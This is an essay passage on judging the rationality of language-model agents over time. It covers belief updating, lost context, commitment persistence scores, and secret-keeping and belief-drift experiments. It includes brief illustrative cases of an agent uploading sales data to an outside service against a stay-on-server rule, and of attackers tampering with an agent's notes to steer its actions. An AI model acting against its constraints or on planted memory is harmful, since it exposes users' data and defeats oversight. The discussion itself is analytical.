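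Podgorski's paper *Rational Delay* is about the same problem in people. Finite thinkers need time to reason, so they always gain reasons before they can fully respond to them. Podgorski argues that this undermines the usual synchronic norms, which leave no room for delay. One such norm is that a thinker should, at every moment, believe what their current evidence supports. If a speed test shows that Birch is too slow for the nightly job, the result is in the agent's context at the first token of its next output. The agent has not yet worked out what the result means, so by this norm it is irrational until it reaches the conclusion, however well it reasons on the way.

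Podgorski argues that the most natural diachronic repairs, which allow the agent some time, fail too. For example, a norm could require the right belief within a fixed period of getting the evidence, but different tasks need different amounts of time. An allowance of 200 tokens is far more than an agent needs to see that a failed installation rules out a library, but it may be far too little to find a bug in a long program.

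Podgorski concludes that his norms on processes should replace norms that directly govern states such as belief and intention. For the speed test, an assessor would ask whether the agent took up the result, whether each stage of its reasoning followed from what came before, and whether it stopped at a sensible point.

A defender of the momentary standard could answer that norms on reasoning are derivative, meaning that reasoning well matters because it tends to leave a thinker with beliefs that fit their evidence at each moment. That may be right about what makes reasoning good, but an assessor still has to look at a stretch of reasoning to apply those norms. The defender could also say that the momentary standard describes an ideal thinker, who draws conclusions instantly. This keeps the standard defensible, but it can't then distinguish good runs from bad ones, because every agent that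 needs time to think violates it.

### Commitments that are never active together

The opposite mistake is to assess too long a stretch and treat everything in it as available at once. An agent may show all its commitments somewhere in a run and still act without some of them. Perrier and Bennett (2026) propose a way to measure this in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*.

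The assessor starts with a list of commitments, such as the agent's role, goals and constraints, and specifies a condition to check in the system for each one. For a privacy rule, the condition might be that the rule's text is in the context. A commitment is active only when its condition holds in a way that can affect what the model produces next. A rule in a file that the agent has not opened is stored but not active.

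Perrier and Bennett divide the run into micro-steps, such as a model call, a tool call, a retrieval or a memory update. The assessor chooses a window of several consecutive micro-steps and checks when each commitment is active. A window has *occurrence* if each commitment is active somewhere in it, and *co-instantiation* if all the commitments are active at the same micro-step. The *weak persistence score* is the share of windows with occurrence, and the *strong persistence score* is the share with co-instantiation. The strong score can never be higher than the weak one, because every window with co-instantiation also has occurrence.

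Suppose an agent keeps three requirements in separate notes: the reports must appear quickly, they must look good, and the sales data must stay on the company's server. A search tool loads only the notes that match the agent's current query.

| Active note | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Looks | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Data stays on the server | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |

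The four windows of three micro-steps are 1–3, 2–4, 3–5 and 4–6. Each note appears in every window, so the weak score is 1. All three notes are active together only at micro-step 5, which falls in two of the four windows, so the strong score is 0.5.

Now suppose the agent uploads the sales data to an outside service at micro-step 6. The last window counts towards the strong score because of micro-step 5, but the data rule was gone when the agent acted. Perrier and Bennett want safety constraints to be active together at the time of action, and a window of three micro-steps doesn't guarantee that. An assessor can fix this by using windows one micro-step long and placing them where the agent acts. The two scores are then the same, and here both are zero. On the momentary standard, the upload may be excusable, since nothing in the context forbade it. On the pattern version of the episode standard,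 the upload counts against the run, because the rule was in the agent's context one micro-step earlier.

Perrier and Bennett also prove that giving an agent a retrieval tool can lower its strong score. If a short block of text states all the commitments, long retrieved passages may push part of it out of the context. If the context has room for only two of three commitments at a time, the strong score is zero no matter how the agent retrieves them.

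An agent can have a commitment in its context without using it. In the original library run, the user's request for both speed and looks stays in the context throughout, so both requirements would count as active at every switch, but the agent reasons from only one of them each time. In the version published in May 2026, Perrier and Bennett accordingly describe co-instantiation as necessary but not sufficient for commitments to govern behaviour jointly.

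Perrier and Bennett give definitions, proofs and an algorithm for computing the scores from a log. They do not report scores for any real agent, and they compare agent designs only through qualitative predictions. For an earlier paper, *Agent Identity Evals* (2025), they ran experiments in which simulated agents talked with a second model. They tested abilities such as recall across turns and recovery after a disturbance, and found that the agents' self-descriptions drifted from the original instructions. Those experiments measured what the agents said, and it is still unknown how often real agents act without all their commitments active.

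### Choices that a model has not written down

If an agent says it has picked a library but doesn't name it, and names Birch ten steps later, can an assessor say that the agent had picked Birch all along? Several groups have tested a simple version of this question by asking models to think of something and keep it secret.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models released up to April 2025. Each conversation began with a request to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it, and an acknowledgement that the model had done so. The researchers then asked whether it was a particular number, running 200 separate trials for each number from 1 to 10. If a model fixes a number before the question and answers honestly, its probabilities of saying yes to the ten questions must add up to 1, because yes is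 the correct answer to exactly one of them, whichever number it fixed.

Seven models had a total of 0 because they never answered yes for any number. Three models had totals fairly close to 1, including an August 2024 version of GPT-4o at 1.085. But when Huang and colleagues changed the range from ten numbers, that model's total rose to 2.18 for three numbers and fell to 0.08 for twenty. Its total near 1 for ten numbers was therefore weak evidence that it had chosen a number.

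In another of their tests, GPT-4o had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects. It finished without contradicting itself in 13.5 per cent of trials. Huang and colleagues attribute the contradictions to the lack of a lasting hidden state, but this can only be part of the explanation, because GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 72.5 per cent of trials when they told it the object at every question and gave it the correct rankings for size, weight and so on.

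In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a model secretly pick one of ten numbers and a second model try to guess it with yes-or-no questions. After each turn, they copied the conversation and asked the first model, in the copy, which number it had picked, so that the question would not affect the game. The answer changed after 17 per cent of turns for Seed-1.6, 38 per cent for DeepSeek-v3.1, 43 per cent for GPT-4o and 100 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With objects or animals instead of numbers, the rates were between 11 and 38 per cent. Luo and colleagues conclude that the models' hidden goals drift.

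Shkolnikov disputes that reading because the question is itself new text that changes the model's state. The answer shows what the model favours after being asked, which need not be anything it held before. He suggests playing the game with no randomness until the final question, then drawing the answer at random. Every run is in the same state until that question, so no run could already have its own number, yet the answers may include any of the ten. If the answers vary in this way, a changed answer in Luo and colleagues' game does not show that the model changed its mind, because it may never have settled on a number. Shkolnikov does not deny that models can have hidden representations, but thinks showing one takes other evidence, such as measurements of the model's internal activity.

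Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, explain why a model needs somewhere to keep a secret. Suppose that "cat" and "cot" both fit everything in a game of Hangman so far, and the player guesses the letter A. The right reply depends on which word is the secret. A model that sees only the public conversation has the same input in both cases, so it can't reliably give the right reply in each. This shows that such a model can't keep a secret that varies between games that look the same. It doesn't prove, as Baldelli and colleagues claim, that the model can't play properly, because a model that used the same word in every game could reply correctly without remembering anything.

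They also measured the effect of giving a model somewhere to store its secret. After four turns they copied the game, asked one copy to reveal the word, and asked other copies about each of five possible words. A model passed if it confirmed only the word it had revealed. They ran 50 games in each condition with two sizes of GPT-OSS and two of Qwen3. When they deleted the models' private reasoning after each turn, the models passed in 2 to 12 per cent of games. When the models kept their reasoning, they passed in 82 to 98 per cent, and when they kept a short private note that they rewrote every turn, in 76 to 100 per cent. Results were more mixed in a second game, in which the model played a patient with a secret illness. Models that kept their reasoning passed in 16 to 82 per cent of those games, partly because one model tended to give the illness away.

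Most of the models in these tests are old, but the Hangman results suggest that an assessor should mainly check which text the agent could still read. Some current models keep their reasoning between turns, so an agent that names Birch privately at step 3 may still be able to read that choice at step 13. If its reasoning never named a library, or the system has deleted that reasoning, the later report is poor evidence of an earlier choice. The assessor can still fault the agent for claiming to have made one, and that fault is in the output containing the claim.

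### One agent or several

Units can also differ in how many simultaneous processes they include. A developer might have two copies of a model research the libraries in parallel. One reports that Alder runs on the user's server, and the other reports that it does not. If the copies are one agent, that agent has contradictory beliefs, whereas two agents would simply disagree.

Hedden (2019) starts from this dependence in *Rationality and Synchronic Identity*. In some puzzle cases, it is unclear how many agents there are. Hedden considers and rejects several criteria for being one agent at a time, and proposes instead that there are vastly more agents than we might have thought. This resembles the view that any collection of physical objects, however scattered, makes up a further object that we usually ignore. On his view, we decide which agents to pay attention to based on why we are calling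 things rational or irrational.

On this view, each copy researching the libraries is an agent, and so is the pair. A developer looking for the source of the false report should judge the copies separately. A user who receives a single answer based on both reports has reason to judge the pair, because whatever combines the reports ought to notice the conflict. Shared training isn't enough to make copies one agent, since copies working for different customers have the same trained model but no way to resolve a disagreement.

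Members of a group may not need to know which member they are. Roelofs argues in *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge* that agents in certain relations could function rationally by thinking in terms of "we" and never "I". Copies with identical contexts might be in that position, though whether to treat them as one player in a decision is a separate question.

One problem with Hedden's view is that if any collection can be an agent, some agent always has contradictory beliefs, even if it consists of two strangers who disagree. Calling an agent irrational then means little until the assessor specifies which agent they mean and why that agent matters. An assessor could also choose whichever unit gives the verdict they want.

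### Fixing the unit

A rule can prevent this. Before judging a run, the assessor should state the suspected fault and the factor that ought to have prevented it, then choose the smallest unit that contains both and in which that factor could have influenced the fault. If no such influence was possible, the assessor should judge the parts separately and attribute the fault to the system's design.

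An assessor should judge an argument that contradicts itself as one output. The repeated switching in the library run should be judged over the session, provided the agent's earlier reasons were still in its context at each switch. If the system had erased them, the assessor should judge each choice by what remained in its context and attribute the repeated switching to how the developer set up the agent's memory. If the agent had a progress log and never opened it, the assessor should judge the switching over the whole deployment, because a note from an earlier session could have stopped it.

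## Judging changes of belief, including after evidence is lost

Suppose an agent is trying to find out why a nightly job crashes, and it suspects the Alder library. It should grow more confident when a test points to Alder and less confident when a test points elsewhere. Conditionalization is the usual rule for how far to move. When a thinker learns *E* and nothing more, their new credence in a hypothesis *H* should equal their old credence in *H* given *E*:

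*P*₁(*H*) = *P*₀(*H* | *E*)

*P*₀ stands for an agent's credences before it learns *E*, and *P*₁ for its credences afterwards. If the agent has a credence of 0.8 that Alder is at fault given a date error in the crash log, and it then finds such an error, its credence that Alder is at fault should become 0.8.

Hedden rejects the rule because it ties present credences to past ones. His replacement, Synchronic Conditionalization, relies on Uniqueness, the claim that each body of evidence makes only one state of belief rational. If Uniqueness is true, there is one rational prior *P*, which gives the plausibility of every claim before any evidence comes in. A thinker whose total evidence is *E* should then have a credence of *P*(*H* | *E*) in *H*, whatever they believed earlier.

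The two rules often agree, and always do if an agent starts from the rational prior and only ever gains evidence. They differ when an agent starts from an unreasonable prior, which Conditionalization requires it to keep and Hedden's rule requires it to drop. They also differ when an agent loses evidence.

### A guaranteed loss

The best-known argument for Conditionalization is about betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, and a diachronic Dutch book spreads those bets over time. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.5 in *E* and 0.8 in *H* given *E*, but plans to have a credence of only 0.6 in *H* if it learns *E*. A bookmaker who knows about the plan, and knows no more than the agent about *E* or *H*, can take 0.1 from it for certain with three bets:

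- **Purchase:** before the agent learns whether *E* is true, it pays 0.8 for a ticket worth 1 if *H* is true. If *E* is false, the bookmaker refunds the price.
- **Side bet:** at the same time, the agent bets 0.1 on *E* at even odds.
- **Sale:** if the agent learns *E*, it sells the bookmaker a ticket on *H* for 0.6.

Each bet is fair by the credences the agent has when it accepts.

| | *E* and *H* | *E* but not *H* | Not *E* |
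|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | +0.2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Side bet | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Sale | −0.4 | +0.6 | no sale |
| Total | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

If *E* is true, the agent has bought a ticket for 0.8 and sold an identical one for 0.6, losing 0.2 whether or not *H* is true. The side bet wins back only half of that loss. Hedden, who credits the argument to the philosopher David Lewis, has the bookmaker add a cent to each offer so that accepting is better than refusing.

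Hedden replies that the agent's earlier and later selves are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In that puzzle, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. By the agent's earlier credences, the purchase is fair and the later sale is a mistake, because it gives up a ticket worth 0.8 for 0.6. By its later credences, the sale is fair and the purchase was the mistake. With the extra cents, each self does better by accepting its trade, though both would prefer that neither had accepted. When two people end up worse off in this way, neither seems irrational. The Dutch book argument assumes that two stages of one person should be judged differently from two people, which Hedden denies.

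This is a good reply to the claim that the later credence of 0.6 must be irrational, but it does less to excuse the plan. Hedden's alternative norm forbids being disposed to abandon one's present credences, so an agent with such a plan breaks it before making any bets. An unplanned shift to 0.6 wouldn't break the norm, but a bookmaker couldn't count on exploiting the shift either, because he has to know which way the credence will move before he decides whether to buy or sell the first ticket.

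The policy version of the episode standard also counts against the plan, and it needs no assumption about earlier and later selves. A developer who shares the agent's initial credences can compare the plan with a policy of conditionalizing. Under the plan, there is a 0.5 chance that the agent will learn *E* and become willing to sell for 0.6 a ticket that the developer values at 0.8. The plan therefore has an expected loss of 0.1 per ticket, which conditionalizing avoids.

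### Deferring to someone better informed

Reflection, a principle due to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, concerns the beliefs a thinker expects to have later. Given that they will later have a credence of *n* in *H*, their credence in *H* now should be *n*:

*P*₀(*H* | *P*₁(*H*) = *n*) = *n*

Hedden illustrates the appeal of Reflection with an envelope of blood test results. If someone tells you that you will be optimistic about your health once you read the results, you should be optimistic already. Reflection is a synchronic norm because it concerns what a thinker now expects to believe later. A similar Dutch book argument supports it.

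Reflection has clear counterexamples, though. Someone who expects to get drunk tonight and overestimate how well they can drive should not adopt that opinion now. Nor should someone eating cereal doubt what they are eating because they won't remember it in ten years. Defenders of Reflection therefore make exceptions for cases in which the thinker expects to be irrational or to have lost evidence. The exception for lost evidence will often apply to software agents. *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on checking summaries, describes compaction as a routine part of long runs, which agent systems trigger well before the context is full. An agent that expects compaction after step 40 has no reason at step 39 to adopt the vaguer opinions it will have at step 41.

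Hedden replaces Reflection with Expert Deference, under which a thinker's credence in *H* should be *n*, given that an expert's credence in *H* is *n*. An expert is anyone the thinker believes to have strictly more evidence than the thinker has and to evaluate it rationally. The expert may be a weather forecaster, a later self or an earlier one. Later selves are usually worth deferring to only because they have usually learned more.

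A thinker can't match the credences of two experts at once if those credences differ. Hedden responds to this worry with Aumann's theorem that if two people share a prior and their credences in a claim are common knowledge between them, those credences must be equal. If Uniqueness is true, rational experts share a prior, so a thinker can't be certain that two particular experts disagree.

Hedden's fuller defence of Expert Deference makes two strong assumptions, that the thinker is certain what the rational prior is and that the expert knows exactly what evidence they have and lack. He borrows a case from the philosopher Timothy Williamson in which the second assumption fails. In a version for software, an agent gives equal credence to a fault in the disk, the memory or the network. It will learn only "disk or network" if the disk is at fault, only "memory or network" if the memory is at fault,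 and "network" if the network is at fault. Its credence that the fault is in the disk or the memory is now 2/3, but it is certain to fall to 1/2 or 0. The case works only if the agent can't tell what it has not learned, because an agent that noticed which message it had received could work out where the fault was. Hedden points out that Reflection also fails here, so the case gives no reason to prefer Reflection to Expert Deference.

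### When evidence drops out of the context

Suppose the agent investigating the crash at first thinks Alder is as likely to be at fault as not, and then finds three independent pieces of evidence. Each piece has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that evidence is if Alder is at fault than if it isn't. The agent updates on each piece by multiplying its odds (the probability that Alder is at fault divided by the probability that it isn't) by that ratio.

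| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 | 1/2 |
| The crash log shows a date error | 4 | 4 | 4/5 |
| A test run without Alder succeeds | 3 | 12 | 12/13 |
| Another user has the same crash without Alder | 1/2 | 6 | 6/7 |

The user has asked the agent to replace Alder only if the agent is more than 80 per cent sure. With a credence of 6/7, or about 0.86, the agent should go ahead. But before it acts, the system clears the result of the test run from the agent's context, and nothing else in the context records that result. The remaining evidence gives odds of 4 × 1/2 = 2, or a credence of 2/3.

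Under Synchronic Conditionalization, the agent's credence should now be 2/3, and it should leave Alder in place. An assessor who applies the momentary standard would approve of that decision and criticize an agent that stayed at 6/7 with nothing to support it. Under Conditionalization, the agent should stay at 6/7, because a thinker's credences may change only when they learn something, and the agent has learned nothing. Hedden thinks this is plainly wrong. Someone who no longer remembers what they had for breakfast shouldn't remain certain that it was cereal. A defender could say that Conditionalization doesn't apply to lost evidence, but then another rule has to cover it.

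The philosopher Michael Titelbaum offers one in his book *Quitting Certainties* (2013), which keeps a diachronic norm but allows for losing certainties as well as gaining them. Between any two times, the thinker's credences should satisfy this condition:

*P*(earlier)(*H* | certainties gained since) = *P*(later)(*H* | certainties lost since)

Between the start of the investigation and the time after the clearing, the agent gains the crash log and the other user's report and, on balance, loses nothing. Its credence after the clearing should therefore equal its initial credence given those two items, which is 2/3. Between the times just before and just after the clearing, the agent loses one certainty, the test result, so its later credence given that result should equal its earlier credence of 6/7. An agent that fell to 2/3 meets this condition, since adding the result back multiplies its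 odds of 2 by 3 to give 6, which is a credence of 6/7. An agent that forgot the result and fell to 1/2 would break the rule.

Hedden considers his own principle simpler and better motivated, even if both give the right results. Titelbaum's rule is easier for an assessor to apply, because the assessor compares the agent with itself and doesn't need to know the one rational prior. The assessor could copy the run after the clearing, put the test result back into the copy's context and see whether its credence returns to about 6/7.

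The pattern version of the episode standard can therefore accept the fall to 2/3 and still count the loss of the test result against the run. Under the policy version, the assessor would look at how the system handles memory. A policy of writing down each result before the system clears it would have kept the agent at 6/7 and required only one line of text. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar training objective, under which a summary is good if the true state of the task can still be predicted from it.

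Sometimes an agent causes its own loss of evidence. Hedden considers a person whose racial bias makes them forget the evidence against something they want to be true. He holds that the bias is irrational but that the resulting belief need not be, at least once the bias has gone. He does count it as irrational to ignore evidence one still has. Similarly, an agent's existing inclination to blame Alder could lead it to leave the one test that cleared Alder out of its own summary. The test was in its context when it wrote the summary, so that output was at fault even by the momentary standard.

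### Shangri-La

An agent can also lose the use of a memory it still has. Hedden quotes a case by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius (2003), in which two roads lead to Shangri-La and guardians toss a fair coin to choose the traveller's route. If it lands heads, the traveller takes the mountain road and keeps the memory of it. If it lands tails, the traveller takes the sea road, and when the traveller arrives, the guardians replace the memory of the sea with a false memory of the mountains.

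Suppose the coin lands heads. While looking at the mountains on the way, the traveller should be certain or nearly certain of being on the mountain road. Inside Shangri-La, they should be only 50 per cent confident that they took it, because they would have the same memory whichever road they had taken, so the memory doesn't change the even odds set by the coin. But they learn nothing on arrival that bears on their route, so according to Conditionalization they should keep their earlier confidence.

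Hedden argues that this traveller no longer knows which road they took, even though their memory is real, because the same belief would have been false if the coin had landed the other way. Titelbaum's rule also gives 1/2 if we compare the traveller's credences before the toss and after arrival, because before the toss their credence in the mountain road, given that they would arrive with a memory of mountains, was 1/2.

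Nobody has tampered with this traveller's memory, so comparing it with the journey would reveal no error. A software agent could be in the same position with a log. Suppose an agent watches a backup succeed and later has only the log line "backup complete" as evidence. If it knows that a faulty script writes the same line after failed backups, the line should not raise its confidence that the backup succeeded, even though the line is true this time.

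### Reading one's own notes

Most notes are better evidence than that. Suppose that, before the system cleared the test result, the agent had saved a note saying that its credence that Alder was at fault was 6/7. Under Impartiality, the agent should treat the note as it would a colleague's testimony. When it wrote the note, the agent had all the evidence it has now, plus the test result. If it also believes that its earlier reasoning was sound, its earlier self counts as an expert, and Expert Deference requires a credence of 6/7. The agent can replace Alder after all. The momentary standard now supports the credence that Conditionalization would have required the agent to keep, but it does so because the agent can read the note today.

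The agent has to avoid counting evidence twice. The crash log and the other user's report are still in its context, but the note's credence of 6/7 already reflects them. If the agent multiplied the note's odds of 6 by their likelihood ratios (4 and 1/2) again, it would get odds of 12 and a credence of 12/13, which is too high. But the agent should update on evidence that arrives after the note. A new test with a likelihood ratio of 1/3 should lower the odds from 6 to 2. The note's writer no longer has strictly more evidence than its reader, so the agent should rely on the note for the old evidence and add the new test itself.

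Notes can also be wrong. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how stored knowledge can drift away from the truth as a system summarizes its own summaries. In a test reported in *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), compressing the context by a factor of 36.7 lost 60 per cent of the facts in it, though that paper is promoting a memory store of its own. So an agent should ask how probable it is that a note is genuine. Let *r* be that probability once the agent has read the note, and suppose that a corrupted note would be no guide to whether Alder is at fault. The agent's credence should then be

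*r* × 6/7 + (1 − *r*) × 2/3

If *r* is 3/4, this comes to about 0.81, just enough to replace Alder. If *r* is below 0.7, the agent should look for more evidence first.

Deliberate tampering can weaken the note as evidence more than random corruption does. Suppose the only people who would alter the note are attackers who want the agent to remove Alder when Alder is not at fault. An altered note would then mean that Alder is innocent, so the last term in the formula would be zero. With *r* at 3/4, the agent's credence that Alder is at fault should be about 0.64, slightly lower than if it had found no note.

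*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends storing the raw records separately from any summaries. An agent that can reread the original test result doesn't have to rely on its own account of it. Separate storage helps most if whatever might corrupt the summaries can't also change the records. A traveller to Shangri-La who had posted a dated photograph to a friend could find out which road they had taken by asking for it back.

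### How firmly to hold a summarized belief

A note that gives only a credence can leave out something the agent will need. When the question is whether Alder is at fault and each new piece of evidence is independent of the old, the agent can keep updating from the figure 6/7 alone. To estimate how often Birch fails to install, it would also need to know how many attempts the estimate is based on. One failure in ten attempts and a hundred in a thousand both give a rate of about 10 per cent, but five further failures should change the first estimate far more. *Beyond Memory* (2026), a paper on agent design, similarly distinguishes a condensed record of past evidence from a consistent estimate of how things now stand.

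In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models keep track of how much evidence a belief rests on. They gave nine open-weight models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, sometimes the full record of 64 coin tosses and sometimes a summary giving the number of heads and tails. The two are equivalent as evidence because the order of the tosses doesn't matter. The researchers then added sixteen new tosses and measured how far each model's estimate moved. From that they calculated how many new tosses the old information was worth to the model, which would be 64 for an ideal reasoner.

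The models gave the full record as much weight as 20 to 53 tosses, depending on the model and the wording of the question, and the summary as much as 9 to 151. The largest models were no closer to the actual 64 than the smallest. For example, if a summary of 32 heads in 64 tosses is followed by 4 heads in 16, an ideal reasoner with no initial view about the coin would lower the probability of heads from 0.5 to about 0.45. One who treated the summary as 9 tosses would lower it to about 0.35, and one who treated it as 151 would lower it to about 0.48.

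Three of the models did much better when they reasoned before answering. They wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then gave the 64 tosses about as much weight as 58 to 67 tosses should have, whether they saw the record or the summary. Li and colleagues also tested three commercial models. GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record, while Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 weighted both at close to 64 tosses. The researchers recommend that compaction preserve the amount of evidence behind a belief as well as the belief, and warn that stating the count helps only if the model then calculates with it.

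This experiment presupposes only the momentary standard. It compares separate runs with equivalent total evidence, and Synchronic Conditionalization requires the same credence in each. If two such runs disagree, an assessor can conclude that at least one has the wrong credence without applying any norm to how either run's beliefs changed.

### Predictable changes of belief

Other experiments examine the changes in belief. A coherent agent may expect to learn something important, but it normally can't expect what it learns to raise or lower its credence on average. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in *E*, 0.8 in *H* given *E*, and 0.4 in *H* if *E* is false. Its present credence in *H* is the average, 0.6. If it will learn whether *E* is true and conditionalize, its later credence is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.4, which also averages 0.6. Statisticians call this the martingale property.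 The agent in the Dutch book violates it by planning to move to 0.6 instead of 0.8 if it learns that *E* is true, so its expected later credence is only 0.5.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested six models for violations, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models worked on forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. They either reasoned step by step or debated with a copy of themselves. At each stage, GPT-4o judged from the text how strongly the model believed an answer, from 0 to 1. The Martingale Score is the slope of the line that best predicts the change in belief from the starting belief. A positive score means that higher starting beliefs tend to rise more, or fall less, than lower ones.

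When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions had positive scores. The averages were 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. A score of 0.1 means that if one belief starts 0.5 higher than another, its change in a single step of reasoning will on average be 0.05 more positive. Telling the models to think critically made little difference to the average score across the experiments, which was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 without it. On forecasting questions, none of the debates produced a score reliably different from zero. Forecasts tended to be less accurate where the score was further from zero, which suggests that the score detects a real weakness.

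However, a forecaster can get a positive score without being incoherent. The martingale property concerns what a thinker should expect by their own probabilities, whereas He and colleagues averaged over actual questions. Suppose a cautious forecaster gives a probability of 0.7 to events that happen nine times in ten, and 0.3 to events that happen one time in ten. Good evidence will usually push the high forecasts up and the low ones down, so the forecaster will get a positive score even if every update is correct. The experiment also covers only what models do when they think further about a question. He and colleagues leave to later research whether models respond properly to outside evidence, such as a test result.

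No single run can fail this test, because a belief that starts high and rises further may have risen for good reasons. The score measures how a way of reasoning behaves across many questions, so it best fits the policy version of the episode standard.

In *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues tracked belief within a run by having Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with the earlier answers still in the context. They read the probability of each option directly from the model. Falck and colleagues (2024) had found violations of the martingale property in artificial tasks such as generating random numbers. Kim and colleagues found them in ordinary questions too, but mainly at the start of a run. In their main illustration, Llama's average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled.

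Llama's answers settled down over long sequences of repeated answers, but only 50 per cent were right on a test of common sense, compared with 78 per cent when it answered once in the normal way. Putting five separately generated answers into the prompt beforehand reduced the drift and restored accuracy to 78 per cent. Kim and colleagues stress that the martingale property is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian reasoning.

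Their test presupposes the pattern version, since it checks whether successive states in a run fit together. A follower of Hedden could still object to the early drift. The context changes as the answers accumulate, but a model's own guesses add nothing to its total evidence about the question, so its credence should stay the same.

### Beliefs in a growing context

In longer runs the context fills with arguments and documents, and models' opinions move with it. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, gave them something to do, and asked again. In one experiment, two models debated moral dilemmas and questions about safety. In another, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures before answering political questions. The researchers also measured behaviour, by giving the models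 tasks in which choosing one tool over another implied taking a side. These are the percentages of cases in which the answer or choice changed:

| Model | Stated belief, after debate | Behaviour, after debate | Stated belief, after reading | Behaviour, after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
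| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |

Grok 4, which took part only in the reading and research experiments, changed its stated belief most after reading, in 27.2 per cent of cases. When the models searched the web themselves, stated beliefs changed less, in 1.7 to 10.8 per cent of cases. A model's stated beliefs can be a poor guide to its behaviour. After web research, GPT-5 changed its stated answer in 1.7 per cent of cases but its behaviour in 9.9 per cent. In ten-round conversations where one model tried to persuade another, most of the change in stated belief came early, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on.

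Comparing a model's first answer with its last presupposes the pattern version, and a difference between them does not by itself show whether the change was rational. On the momentary standard, the right last answer depends on everything then in the context, including the other side's arguments, so a model that met a good argument should have moved. The percentages in the table do not distinguish that change from giving in to repetition. A model that read only one side of a political question also had a reason to discount what it read, if it could tell that the selection was one-sided. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark for long conversations, includes tests meant to separate revision in response to evidence from drift under conversational pressure.

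## Judging a sequence of choices

An agent that expects its priorities to change can allow for the change when it chooses. Suppose the agent has built the report program with Alder and can either deliver it now or polish the layout first. If it polishes first, it will then have to choose between delivering the polished program and redesigning the reports from scratch. The agent knows in advance that working on the layout will make it care more about looks.

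| What the agent does | Value by its priorities at the first choice | Value by its priorities at the second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers at once | 8 | |
| Polishes, then delivers | 9 | 6 |
| Polishes, then redesigns | 5 | 9 |

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, use these numbers in an abstract example with the same structure.

A *myopic* agent treats each choice as if it were its only one. It compares the present program, worth 8, with a polished one, worth 9, so it polishes. At the second choice it prefers a redesign, and it ends with the outcome it first valued at 5. A *sophisticated* agent predicts its later choice and works backwards from it. Because polishing would lead to a redesign, it compares 8 with 5 and delivers the present program at once. A *resolute* agent plans to polish and then deliver, keeps to the plan at the second choice, and gets 9.

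Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, takes his definition of myopic choice partly from the philosopher Edward McClennen and distinguishes it from naive choice, in which an agent starts on the best available plan without asking whether it will keep to it. In this example, a naive agent also polishes and then redesigns. The economist Peter Hammond, one of the sources for both naive and sophisticated choice, used the example of someone tempted to try an addictive drug who would most like to try it and stop, but won't want to stop once they have started.

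Sophisticated choice meets the momentary standard at every step. Myopic choice meets it only if the agent has no reason to expect the second choice or the change in its priorities, since otherwise it is ignoring information it has. Resolute choice fails the momentary standard at the second choice, where the agent accepts 6 when it could have 9. However, resolute choice is the best of the three under the policy version of the episode standard if the assessor values the results by the agent's original priorities. Using those priorities is reasonable if they were also the user's.

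McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). Gustafsson rejects it on the basis of Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on the parts of the decision tree that the agent can still reach. By the second choice, the agent can no longer deliver at once, so under this principle that option doesn't affect whether the second choice is rational.

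### How an agent could be resolute

On the simplest account of resolute choice, the agent delivers the polished program although it now prefers a redesign. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because an agent's preferences should already reflect everything it cares about. A defender could reply that keeping to the plan is better than never having adopted it, by 9 to 8. But those values are from the first choice, and at the second the agent is choosing between delivery and a redesign, which it now prefers.

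Other accounts change what the agent wants or can do. Adopting the plan might revise its preferences, so that it no longer wants a redesign. The plan might remove its ability to do anything else, as the ropes did for Odysseus when he sailed past the Sirens. Or the agent might value keeping to its plans for its own sake. Gustafsson considers these accounts as ways of defending unusual preferences against the charge that they lead to losses. He objects that if an agent has to revise its preferences to avoid a loss, it has in effect admitted that they were faulty. The ability to bind itself is an extra option that the agent may not have. He also thinks that having made a plan is not in itself a reason to carry it out.

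The polishing example is easier, because nobody needs to defend the agent's later priorities. A developer could remove the redesign tool, or the agent could write the user's priorities into its notes and correct its drift by reading them. If it then delivers the polished program, it passes the momentary standard, because it prefers delivery at that time or can do nothing else. The two standards give different verdicts only when an agent keeps to a plan against its present preferences.

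### Parfit's hitchhiker

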